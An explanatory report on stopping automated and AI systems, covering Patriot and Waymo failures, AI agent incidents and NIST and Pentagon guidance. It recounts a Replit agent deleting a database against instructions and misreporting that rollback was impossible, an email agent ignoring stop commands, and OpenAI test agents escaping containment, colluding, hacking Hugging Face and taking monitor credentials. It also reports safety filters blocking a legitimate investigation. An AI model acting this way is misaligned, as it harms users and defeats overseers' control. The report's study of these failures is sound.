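On 23 March a battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. In findings published in 2004, the UK Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry concluded that the computer had mistaken the jet for a missile that homes in on radar stations. The rules for recognising such missiles were too broad for the conditions in Iraq. The battery sent a radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no reply, probably because of a fault on the Tornado. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

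The battery's crew could have prevented the launch by doing nothing. The inquiry thought that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed. But waiting meant risking their lives on the chance that the computer was wrong, and their training had taught them to recognise threats in general rather than to spot false alarms. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they also had little outside information to check the computer's classification against.

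The second loss came on 2 April, when Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18. In *Army of None* (2018), the former Pentagon official Paul Scharre recounts that a false ballistic missile track appeared on the screens and an officer ordered the launchers brought to readiness. She did not order anyone to fire, but the battery was in automatic mode and fired on its own once the launchers were ready. The people who took the launchers off standby didn't realise that standby was the only thing preventing a launch.

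In 2005, the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance and described a largely automatic system whose crews were trained to trust the software. That would make sense under a heavy missile attack, when there may be no time for anything else. In Iraq, however, coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 missions, while Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles. With more than 4,000 friendly flights for every missile, even a very small rate of misidentification would produce about as many false alarms as true ones.

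The panel recommended giving operators more involvement and control, and later US military policy on autonomous weapons addresses the same problem. The panel also judged that Patriot had destroyed eight of the nine missiles and probably the ninth. If the crews had hesitated over any of them, more people might have died than the two mistakes killed, so simply distrusting their computers would not have been the right response.

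### Waymo on California's freeways, November 2026

On 5 November 2026, three driverless Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get around California Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 while workers cleared debris.

This manoeuvre, called a traffic break, is an instruction to stop, and human drivers generally understand it without being told. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes the car edging towards a gap beside the patrol cars and hesitating, until an officer swerved into the gap and it fell back into line. The officers had no contact with Waymo before or afterwards. Their instruction had no effect on the car, which fell back only when it was physically blocked. Its software probably treated the patrol cars as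 slow traffic with a space beside it, and there is no sign that the car was trying to evade the police.

California had adopted rules in April that let outsiders intervene. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists a two-way link that companies must answer within 30 seconds, manual override access for emergency services, and orders to clear driverless cars from an area within two minutes. The state is phasing in some of the rules. These measures suit a fire or a police standoff better than a moving roadblock, because a car at 65 miles an hour covers more than half a mile in 30 seconds, and an officer leading a traffic break would have little time to call the company about each approaching car.

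Waymo's cars had already driven past ramp-closure signs into freeway work zones in Phoenix six times on two days in April, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the federal road-safety agency. Elliot Slade was a passenger during a similar incident on Route 101. In ABC7 Los Angeles' *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026), he says the car "went through the cones and then sped up straight away", and police followed it. Waymo suspended freeway rides in May and recalled about 4,000 vehicles. It updated the software and began returning to freeways on 29 July.

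In his calculation for a grounded fleet, Bishop assumed that each repair has some chance of failing, and here one did. After the November incidents, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, finding that their repeated entries into work zones were an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets. The officers on Interstate 280 had stopped one car within moments, but the fleet kept using California's freeways until the DMV's order on 11 November, five days later.

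The order stopped only freeway driving. Waymo's cars still make over half a million trips a week on ordinary streets, according to Inquisitr's *Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets* (2026). To return to the freeways, the company must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations.

Waymo says the Route 101 incidents caused no injuries or collisions, unlike the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian or the 2023 crash in which a Cruise robotaxi dragged one. In Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026), the company estimates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over 271 million miles. This implies about 185 crashes instead of roughly 1,025. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety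 found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports a range from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco.

These figures don't conflict with the DMV's finding. Closed lanes make up a tiny part of the 271 million miles, so a car could handle them badly and endanger the people working there, yet still have an excellent average.

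### What the cases share and where they differ

| Case | AI? | What could stop it | How long it took | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | No | Nothing prepared for the router | About 45 minutes | Over $460 million |
| Flash crash | No | Automatic pause in one market | The pause began within a second of the sharpest drop | Thousands of cancelled share trades |
| 737 MAX | No | Cut-out switches | Unused on one flight, too late on the other | 346 lives |
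| Patriot | No | Crew holding fire; launchers on standby | About a minute to decide in the Tornado case | 3 lives |
| Waymo | Yes | Patrol car; state order | Moments for one car, five days for the fleet | No injuries reported |

In the cases that went badly, people rarely had both the knowledge and the means to intervene in time. Knight's managers could see the positions growing but had no prepared way to halt them. The Lion Air pilots had a working switch that would have stopped the software, but they didn't know about the software. The highway patrol officers knew what the car should do but had no way to send it commands. Stop Logic avoided this problem because it both detected the fall and paused the market.

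A faster stop would have helped more in some of these cases than in others. At Knight, every minute saved would have reduced the loss. On the Ethiopian flight, cutting the motor was useful only while the pilots could still turn the wheel, so it became much less useful within a minute or two. With Patriot, nearly all the harm came from a single launch, so better recognition rules or a delay before firing would have done more to protect the Tornado's crew than a better stop button.

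The cases also differ in what happens if someone stops the system by mistake. A needless five-second pause does almost no harm to a futures market. A needless disconnection would have cost Knight some business and annoyed its customers. A Patriot crew that wrongly holds fire may die, which is a large part of why the designers automated the decision.

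## What has happened when AI agents had to be stopped?

AI agents like the refund shop's have also failed in well-documented cases since 2025. Two of these failures affected people using an agent for everyday work. In a much larger one, test agents at OpenAI broke into another company's servers, and OpenAI took a week to find out that the intruders were its own agents.

### A code freeze that was only an instruction

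In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit, a service whose coding agent writes and runs programs from instructions in plain English. He had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the software, and had repeatedly told the agent to leave everything alone, but it deleted the live database. According to the AI Incident Database's *Replit*, the agent also fabricated test results and data.

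A code freeze normally holds because engineers respect it or because software rejects their changes. This one seems to have existed only as text given to the model, while the agent program kept its access to the live database. The refund shop would be in the same position if it told its agent to stop paying but let it keep the payment key. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible", in a post that LatestLY reproduces.

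A stop button would hardly have helped, because one command can delete a database in moments. The outcome depended on whether Lemkin could recover the data. The agent told him that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database, but the rollback worked when he tried it. The Stack found that Replit's quick-start documentation already described rollback as covering database changes.

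The false answer delayed the recovery. A language model can confidently state what is recoverable without having checked, so after a failure people should check the documentation, the backups or with the vendor's staff instead. A recovery plan needs to be independent of the failed system for the same reason a stop mechanism does.

According to Fortune (2025), Replit began automatically separating development databases from those used by live applications, improved its rollback system and worked on a "planning-only" mode, in which users can discuss changes with the agent without risking live code. The separation probably matters most, since it protects live data even when the model doesn't follow its instructions.

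### An inbox and a Mac mini

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her main inbox after trying it for weeks on a small test inbox. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to" (TechBriefly, 2026). The agent started deleting messages without asking and continued even though she repeatedly told it to stop.

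Yue says the agent lost her instruction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a long session reaches that limit, the agent program condenses earlier text, a step called context compaction, and can drop a sentence that forbids something. Her main inbox was large enough to trigger this and the test inbox evidently wasn't, so the fault hadn't appeared during weeks of use there. The cause isn't fully settled. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reproduces replies in which Yue adds that she had earlier deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find, and might have missed one.

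She had two ways to stop the agent. Messaging it from her phone would work only if the model processed the message and complied, and the model was the part that had gone wrong. Shutting down the software on the Mac mini where it ran would work whatever the model produced. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote, and described running to the computer as if to defuse a bomb. According to a message quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, the deletions stopped only when she had killed every process on the machine.

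Yue noticed the problem and decided what to do almost at once, so an alarm would not have saved her any time. Nearly all of her time to halt went into stopping the agent, and an off switch she could use from her phone would have avoided most of that delay. If she had been on a train, the agent might have worked through the whole inbox before she could stop it.

TechBriefly reports that the agent deleted more than 200 emails, whereas AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes only an attempt to delete them. Many email services keep deleted messages in a bin for a few weeks, so a user who stops an agent like this one can often recover most of what it deleted. The agent apologized to Yue and promised that it wouldn't happen again, but compaction could drop that promise too.

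According to Fortune (2026), Yue, who works on AI safety, was for a day the most talked-about person at Meta. Her expertise didn't make the agent obey when she told it to stop, and most people who install such an agent know far less about what to do when it ignores them.

### OpenAI's test agents and Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran them on sealed-off computers and left out the safeguards of its public products so it could measure their full ability. In July, agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers.

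OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' actions. They found that some 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged 70,000 messages on an improvised message board, and that 700 of them joined the intrusion, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

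People at OpenAI had several chances to halt the agents before that. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI gives dates and times that make it possible to follow who noticed what:

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The significance did not reach the leaders who handled the July outage |
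| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on OpenAI's research network | On-call staff traced it to the test and advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | Agents had overloaded a shared server and gained administrator control of it | Staff took the server offline, revoked credentials, rebuilt it and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 13 July | Hugging Face's security team was dealing with an intruder | It cut off network access |
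| 17 July | OpenAI had learned of Hugging Face's public announcement | It asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | An alert at 12:03 UTC flagged odd use of credentials at OpenAI | Staff began stopping the test runs at 17:37 |
| 20 July | The two companies found the same stolen credentials in their investigations | OpenAI told Hugging Face and blocked the test completely |

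On 27 June, an alert reached staff who could have had the run stopped. They correctly identified the source of the activity, then let it continue. Their reasoning isn't public, but a test in which models are told to hack will naturally set off alarms about hacking, which makes a real warning easy to dismiss. OpenAI didn't begin stopping the runs for another 22 days.

The clean-up of 5 July came closest to ending the trouble. Taking the server offline removed the message board, and engineers repaired the weaknesses they had found. But the people in charge still didn't understand that the agents had been coordinating, so they treated the episode as a damaged server and restarted the tests. Agents were back on the internet within about a day. The restart mattered as much as any decision to stop, and Perez argues in *The Law of Stop* that most rules on halting AI neglect the conditions for starting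 again.

### Who could stop what

Hugging Face was able to halt the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible, because cutting off the network works on any intruder. In its *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, the company wrote that it still didn't know which model was behind the attack.

Hugging Face could have acted sooner. The agents first extracted secrets from a production server early on Saturday 11 July, and noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* puts their last action at 14:14 UTC on Monday, about 58 hours later. Hugging Face's security tools raised alerts during the attack, but nobody connected them at the time. The company has since arranged for serious alerts to reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

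Finding the source was harder. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse and first tried commercial AI models. The providers' safety filters, a kind of automatic stop, blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then switched to an openly available model on its own computers and did in hours what would usually take days.

Hugging Face's stop protected only Hugging Face. The company could not halt the agents themselves, which were running on OpenAI's computers and continued for another six days. During that time they turned to OpenAI's internal systems, and on 19 July they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI was relying on that tool to raise the alarm, but the tool was no longer independent of the agents once they could get its credentials.

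OpenAI, by contrast, could stop the agents but didn't know they were the intruders. It made the connection seven days after Hugging Face had cut them off and four days after Hugging Face's announcement. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said Hugging Face had "detected and stopped the activity" but added that its own security team had also discovered it internally. The later timeline shows two separate discoveries, six days apart. OpenAI's alert concerned its own servers and came after the intrusion at Hugging Face was over.

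Nearly twelve days passed between the agents' return to the internet on 8 July and the moment staff began stopping the runs on 19 July. The alert came five and a half hours before the end of that period, so a perfect off switch, pressed immediately, would have stopped the agents at most five and a half hours sooner. Those hours mattered, because the agents read the 956 secrets during them, but earlier recognition could have stopped the agents almost twelve days sooner and spared Hugging Face entirely.

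Stopping the runs wasn't enough either. Responders had to delete 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. On 19 July, agents built on a different model found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. OpenAI reported that the family of research models was shut down by 23 July, and it stopped all training and use of the main one on 25 July. On 29 July, it found another version from the same family still running.

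Both companies could rebuild servers and replace credentials so that the stolen ones no longer worked, but they could not undo the copying of private code and data. The lasting harm was modest because the agents happened to be looking for help with a test. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with the public models and datasets that other developers download.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) includes extracts from the written reasoning of agents that held back on their own. Several describe the activity as unethical and decline to take part. But a pause offers little protection if any other agent can lift it. Another agent paused because the attack seemed to fall outside its task, then went ahead when a different agent posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, which it treated as authorisation.

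### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI accepts that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response" and says it is setting clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. When a monitor raises one of the most severe alerts, responders now have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and they are expected to pause the activity if they can't. On 27 June, staff found that the activity was real but let the run continue. Under the new rule, that finding would have been a reason to pause if the alert had counted as severe enough.

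OpenAI is also building tools to halt tests across the organisation and to end a test automatically if nobody answers the alert. It eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic in severe cases. Wrongly pausing a test wastes little more than time and computing, so OpenAI can tolerate more false stops in testing than in a product that customers depend on.

OpenAI estimates that the software it now uses to monitor models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, though the team would still have had to respond effectively. OpenAI had such monitors before the incident, but they weren't running on these tests. The estimate may be generous, because OpenAI tuned the monitoring used in its investigation to the behaviour that the incident had revealed.

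Axios reports that in the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release testing. Members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's admission.

### How often does anyone stop a harmful system?

Perez's study, which found no stop in roughly 80% of 1,213 incidents, gives a better indication of how common such failures are than three cases can. The incidents come from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and most are far smaller than the one at Hugging Face. Two language models from different laboratories coded the incidents using a protocol that Perez had fixed in advance, so nobody could adjust the categories to suit the results.

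Someone or something stopped the system in the other 240 or so. Perez left nearly 200 of the original 1,400 incidents out of the analysis, but even if all of them had ended in a stop, about 69% of the 1,400 would still have ended without one.

In cases where a stop would have been possible but didn't happen, Perez asked whether the legal authority or the technical capacity to stop the system was missing. For informational, economic and societal harms, the gap was mostly legal or institutional. For instance, a company can easily switch off a chatbot that spreads a false accusation, but the person accused may have no way to make the company do so. For physical harms and for agents, the gap was mostly technical. Yue's case fits this pattern because nobody disputed her right to stop her own agent, but she couldn't do it from where she was.

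If this finding holds, a new legal power to order a shutdown would help more with harmful content than with runaway agents, because runaway agents first require a working way to stop them. The OpenAI incident doesn't fit neatly into either category, because OpenAI had both the authority and the technical means to halt its test runs in June but misunderstood the evidence it had. Perez's broader theory allows for this by treating the evidence that should trigger a stop as a separate element.

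The 80% figure describes reported incidents, which are a skewed sample. When someone halts a faulty agent before it does damage, there is usually nothing to report, so the database probably contains too few successful stops. A report written in the first days of an incident may also omit a stop that came later. Both would make stops look rarer than they are. Unnoticed harms would make stops look more common, because nobody stops or reports them.

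The coding also has weaknesses. Using models from two laboratories reduces the effect of one model's quirks, but different models often make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated people. The models' coding also depends on what the reports contain. The database's summary of the Replit case mentions "significant data loss", although Lemkin recovered his data, and its entry on Yue describes the agent as only attempting to delete emails that, according to other accounts, were gone. The split between legal and technical gaps is even less certain, because for each incident the models had to judge whether a stop that never happened would have been possible.

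## What do NIST and the US Department of Defense ask for?

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI began writing clearer rules on who can stop a test run. NIST and the US Department of Defense had published guidance on stopping AI systems years earlier, NIST for organisations of every kind and the Department of Defense for its own systems, including weapons. Both want organisations to be able to stop an AI system that goes wrong, but neither sets a specific time limit for doing so.

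### NIST's framework

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, released on 26 January 2023, is a voluntary guide for organisations that build, buy or use AI. NIST is now revising it. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 asked NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity programmes and climate change. Those changes would not affect the parts about stopping AI systems. No public draft seems to have appeared, so the 2023 text is still the one to use.

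NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* lists safety as one of seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. Under a definition from an international standard, a system is safe if it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions. NIST recommends realistic testing, real-time monitoring and the ability to shut down, modify or intervene in a system that doesn't behave as expected. It adds that people may have to intervene when a system can't detect or correct its own errors. If severe harm is already occurring or catastrophic risks are present, NIST says development and deployment should cease "in a safe manner" until the organisation can manage the risk.

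The detailed guidance is in NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), which divides the work into four functions. Organisations govern (set policies and roles), map (work out the setting and its risks), measure (test and monitor) and manage (respond). NIST lists the outcomes it wants under each function and leaves organisations free to choose among them. Seven of these outcomes bear most directly on stopping:

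| Outcome | What NIST wants | What it could mean for the refund shop |
|---|---|---|
| GOVERN 1.7 | Procedures for retiring AI systems safely | Closing down the agent leaves no payment half made |
| GOVERN 3.2 | Defined roles for people who work with AI or oversee it | The night clerk knows whether to approve refunds or only watch them |
| MAP 3.5 | Oversight processes that someone has defined, assessed and documented | The shop checks that a clerk can in fact spot bad refunds |
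| MEASURE 2.6 | Regular safety evaluation, and a system that can fail safely | The shop times how long a halt takes |
| MANAGE 2.3 | Procedures for responding to a previously unknown risk | Staff have a plan for a trick that nobody has seen before |
| MANAGE 2.4 | Mechanisms and assigned responsibilities for superseding, disengaging or deactivating a system | There is a payment cut-off, and someone on duty who knows when to use it |
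| MANAGE 4.1 | Monitoring after release, with plans for appeal, override, incident response and recovery | Customers can challenge a decision and staff can correct it |

NIST's MANAGE 2.4 covers both the mechanism for stopping a system and the people responsible for using it, and a stop can fail if either is missing. Knight Capital's engineers had no instructions for stopping their system, while Summer Yue could not reach a switch to stop hers.

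Of the seven outcomes, only MEASURE 2.6 mentions time. NIST wants safety metrics to reflect "response times for AI system failures" but sets no target, and leaves each organisation to decide how much risk it will tolerate. An organisation can work out a target from that tolerance. If the refund shop can tolerate a loss of $50,000 and a faulty agent pays out $200 a second, the shop has about four minutes to halt it. But NIST doesn't tell organisations to do this calculation, so a shop could follow the framework and never discover that its 45-minute halt is ten times too slow.

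MANAGE 2.4 applies to systems whose performance or outcomes are "inconsistent with intended use", but a system can do harm while working as its owner intended. People may also misjudge whether a system's behaviour is consistent with that use, as OpenAI's staff apparently did with the alert of 27 June.

### What the Playbook adds

The Playbook, an online companion to the framework, is more specific about when to stop. NIST begins the entry on MANAGE 2.4 by cautioning that a departure from intended use doesn't always increase risk, so not every oddity calls for action. It then lists circumstances in which an organisation may need to bypass, disengage or deactivate a system:

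- The system has reached the end of its life.
- The risks exceed the organisation's tolerance.
- The organisation lacks the capacity to reduce the risks adequately.
- The feasible ways of reducing the risks wouldn't satisfy the law, standards or norms.
- Monitoring reveals an impending risk, and nobody can find or carry out a remedy in time.

The item on impending risk supports stopping a system before harm occurs and before anyone knows the cause. It would have given Knight's staff good grounds to disconnect the router within minutes. However, three of the five items apply only after someone has considered a remedy and found it inadequate. Staff who take the list literally could spend the first half-hour looking for a fix, as Knight's did.

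OpenAI's new rule for its most severe alerts instead makes a pause the default. An organisation using the Playbook can get a similar effect by setting a threshold in advance, such as $10,000 of refunds an hour, and treating any breach as a reason to stop. NIST recommends setting such thresholds and reviewing them regularly.

Most of the Playbook's other suggestions cover preparing for a stop and dealing with its aftermath. Before a stop, the refund shop would arrange a backup, such as staff who can process refunds by hand, and find out what else depends on the agent. Afterward, it would preserve the records, look for the root cause and set the requirements a repaired agent must meet before it is used again. The advice about restarting is perhaps the most valuable, because OpenAI's agents were back on the internet so soon after the tests resumed in July.

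The entry suggests reviewing the procedures for a stop, but it doesn't recommend a drill that halts a running system to see whether they work. A drill at 3 a.m. would reveal if the only person with the password was asleep, which a review of documents might miss. NIST comes closer to suggesting a drill in the entry on MANAGE 2.3, which recommends verifying the processes for deactivating systems. The Playbook's reading list also includes Chaos Monkey, a Netflix tool that switches off the company's own servers at random to check that its service survives.

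When an organisation rents its AI model, the vendor may be the only one who can fix it. NIST recommends checking contingency plans for other companies' AI systems too, and decommissioning any systems that exceed the organisation's risk tolerance. It also suggests limits that protect against fast, irreversible actions, including throttling and business rules that restrict what a system can output.

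### Generative AI and agents

In July 2024 NIST published a supplement, the Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1). Under MANAGE 2.4 it suggests that organisations write specific criteria for deactivating a system and review them regularly. When a system meets the criteria, staff should escalate it to whoever has authority over risk. The Profile also recommends a plan for telling users the reason for a shutdown, the alternatives and whom to contact.

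GOVERN 1.7 of the Profile calls for protocols to ensure that an organisation can deactivate its generative AI systems when necessary. It lists factors to consider when retiring a system, including other systems that depend on it and users' emotional entanglement with it. Unlike shutting down a factory machine, abruptly closing a companion chatbot may distress people who talk to it every day.

The Profile gives little guidance on agents. Its twelve risks mostly concern what a model produces, such as false statements or dangerous instructions, rather than what an agent does with a company's accounts. It recommends giving people timelines for repairing a fault, but not for stopping the faulty system.

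NIST began to address agents more directly in 2026. A draft that NIST (2026) released on 9 November classifies attacks on agentic systems and ways to mitigate them, and is open for comment until 18 December. It is meant to give later standards and practice guides a common vocabulary, so it is unlikely to specify how fast to stop an agent. Another draft, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), covers testing and evaluation across different uses of AI.

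A third project, a version of the framework for critical infrastructure, may matter more for stopping AI systems. NIST released a concept note for it in April. Response times are easier to set for a particular kind of plant than for AI in general, because operators know how quickly a problem with a pump or a power line becomes serious.

### The Pentagon's "governable" principle

The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War, took up the subject before NIST did. In October 2019 the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, proposed five ethical principles for military AI in its *AI Principles*: the department's systems should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. A governable system can detect and avoid unintended harm, and a person or an automated mechanism can disengage or deactivate it if it misbehaves.

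The Board expected AI systems to fail, sometimes in surprising ways. It thought people could not supervise every action, given the scale, speed and cost involved, so it wanted engineers to build in ways to interrupt or isolate a system where appropriate. It also wanted systems to detect when they were operating outside the conditions they were designed for. Depending on the task, a system might then ask an operator for guidance or halt by itself.

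But the Board did not propose that every military AI system have a complete off switch. It explained in a footnote that the department already uses non-AI weapons that nobody can turn off or recall after a certain point, and that a stricter standard for AI could constrain the department. American intercontinental missiles, for example, can't be recalled after launch. The Board still considered it reasonable to worry that AI systems might learn to disobey commands, and chose its wording as a compromise.

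The defense secretary adopted a revised version on 21 February 2020. The differences look small:

| Part of the principle | Board's proposal, 2019 | Adopted text, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI should detect and avoid | "unintended harm or disruption" | "unintended consequences" |
| Who or what stops it | "human or automated disengagement or deactivation" | "the ability to disengage or deactivate", with no mention of who or what |
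| Which behaviour calls for a stop | "unintended escalatory or other behavior" | "unintended behavior" |

Removing "escalatory" didn't narrow the principle, since "or other" had already covered everything else, but it did remove a useful warning. The Board was worried about AI systems on opposing sides reacting to each other and escalating a conflict further than anyone intended, which it compared to a flash crash. In that case each system might be following its instructions, so an operator watching only one might see nothing unintended.

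Removing "human or automated" had a larger effect. The Board's version explicitly allowed automatic stops, but the adopted text neither mentions them nor rules them out. Neither version guarantees that a person can stop the system. A project team could satisfy the 2020 text with an operator's switch, an automatic cut-off or both, and the text contains no guidance on which to choose.

The department then tried to put the principles into practice. Its Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway of June 2022 calls for a testing framework that combines real-time monitoring, measures of an algorithm's confidence, and user feedback. These could provide evidence that a system should be stopped, but the Pathway doesn't set the confidence level at which someone should act.

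The department's Responsible AI Toolkit, a voluntary online guide, followed in November 2023. It takes project teams through assessments, ending with continuous monitoring. The toolkit builds partly on NIST's framework and partly on guidelines from the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that works with technology companies. Under those guidelines, teams should identify a rollback process before they start building a system. This is the right time to plan for rollback, because a team that adds it later may find that the system never kept the records needed to do it.

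### Directive 3000.09 and the end of an engagement

For weapons, the Department of Defense has a policy that binds its staff and commanders more firmly than principles do, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can choose and attack targets without further human action, and a semi-autonomous weapon as one that attacks only targets an operator has selected.

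The directive's main requirement is that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person need not approve each shot. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that the department treats "appropriate" as a flexible term, and human judgment as broader involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon. An officer who switches on an automatic defence system because a missile attack is likely may have exercised that judgment, even if the system then fires by itself.

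Three provisions deal with stopping. A weapon must complete its engagement within the time and area that the commander and operator intend. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. Its controls must also give trained operators feedback on its status and clear procedures for turning its functions on and off. Clearer feedback might have prevented the accidental Patriot launch of April 2003.

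The directive comes closest to a standard for speed when it defines an operator-supervised weapon as an autonomous weapon whose operators can intervene and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". This ties the required speed to the harm rather than to a fixed number of seconds. Commanders and engineers must still decide what damage is unacceptable.

The directive doesn't ban any type of weapon, though Lawfare notes that this is widely misunderstood, even inside the department. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The deputy defense secretary can waive most of the review for urgent military need. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review, which means either no project had qualified for it or those that did had received waivers.

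Supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from the senior review if they target objects such as missiles rather than people. They must still meet the directive's other requirements, including those on ending engagements and deactivation.

The directive excludes cyber capabilities and systems that aren't weapons, so it is unclear how far it covers a program that picks targets and assigns them to drones. *Defining Autonomy*, by two analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues that such software belongs inside the definition because the decision to strike is increasingly made there. If they are right, a stop on each drone isn't enough, because the targeting program can send another drone when an operator disables one.

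### What applies in late 2026

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy that treats moving too slowly as a bigger risk than imperfectly aligned AI. In it, he directed the department to require AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, this order implied a reassessment of earlier restraints. The strategy did not expressly withdraw the governable principle, which Directive 3000.09 still incorporates.

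The demand for "any lawful use" led to a dispute with Anthropic, one of the department's suppliers. Anthropic's terms ruled out using its models in fully autonomous weapons or for domestic mass surveillance, and the company refused to drop those limits. It argued that current models weren't reliable enough to run weapons without people. The department answered that the law and the military's own rules, not a supplier, should govern how it uses a product. In February and March it took what Arms Control Today calls unprecedented coercive actions, including declaring Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued.

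Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons that pass review, so it could not have settled the argument. Anthropic wanted a limit that the department couldn't waive, which was reasonable because the department can change its own directive whenever it likes. The department wanted to avoid depending on a private company's consent in a war. That was also reasonable, because a supplier that can forbid a use might forbid one that soldiers' lives depend on.

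On 5 June President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, known as NSPM-11, that supported the department's position. It orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products, according to *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring. Carahsoft, which sells software to government agencies, summarises another provision as requiring that no vendor or adversary be able to disable, degrade or modify a fielded system without federal knowledge and approval.

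This provision removes one way to stop a faulty system. A vendor may be the first to discover a dangerous fault because it sees the same model failing for several customers at once. Under NSPM-11 it would need approval before disabling the military's copies, and the fault could do harm before approval came. The rule is understandable, though, because if a vendor can switch off a weapon in the middle of a battle, so can anyone who breaks into the vendor's systems or pressures its staff. Letting the vendor alert, at any hour, an officer with the authority to stop the system would shorten the delay without giving the vendor the power to disable it.

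NSPM-11 retains stopping as part of a broader requirement for control. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes a duty to assure that fielded systems are "robust, steerable, controllable". CSIS explains that the memorandum uses "controllable" to mean that people can monitor a system's outcomes and take corrective action, which is broader than deactivating it. The requirement applies to AI systems in general as well as to weapons.

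The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* also gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and ordered annual reviews after that. It is unclear whether the department has issued the update, so the 2023 text remains the best public guide. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes the reviews as a way to ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command, but some Democrats in Congress fear that the update will weaken human input, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. NOTUS also notes that the directive lacks specific testing protocols for AI. The 2023 text leaves those protocols to the department's technology and testing offices.

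The department is preparing to use many more of these weapons. Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials want the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027 and to build large numbers of affordable uncrewed systems quickly. Any weakness in how these weapons stop would then affect many of them.

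### Can a weapon have a stop that the enemy can't use?

Soldiers have a serious objection to stops that work by radio. An uncrewed weapon most needs autonomy when it loses contact with its operator, and at that moment the operator can't tell it to stop. CSIS notes that today's drones mostly depend on a continuous link, which can be broken by enemy jamming, hills, distance or the curve of the Earth. Many then crash or drift off course. If armies solve this by letting drones carry on alone, they can no longer call them back.

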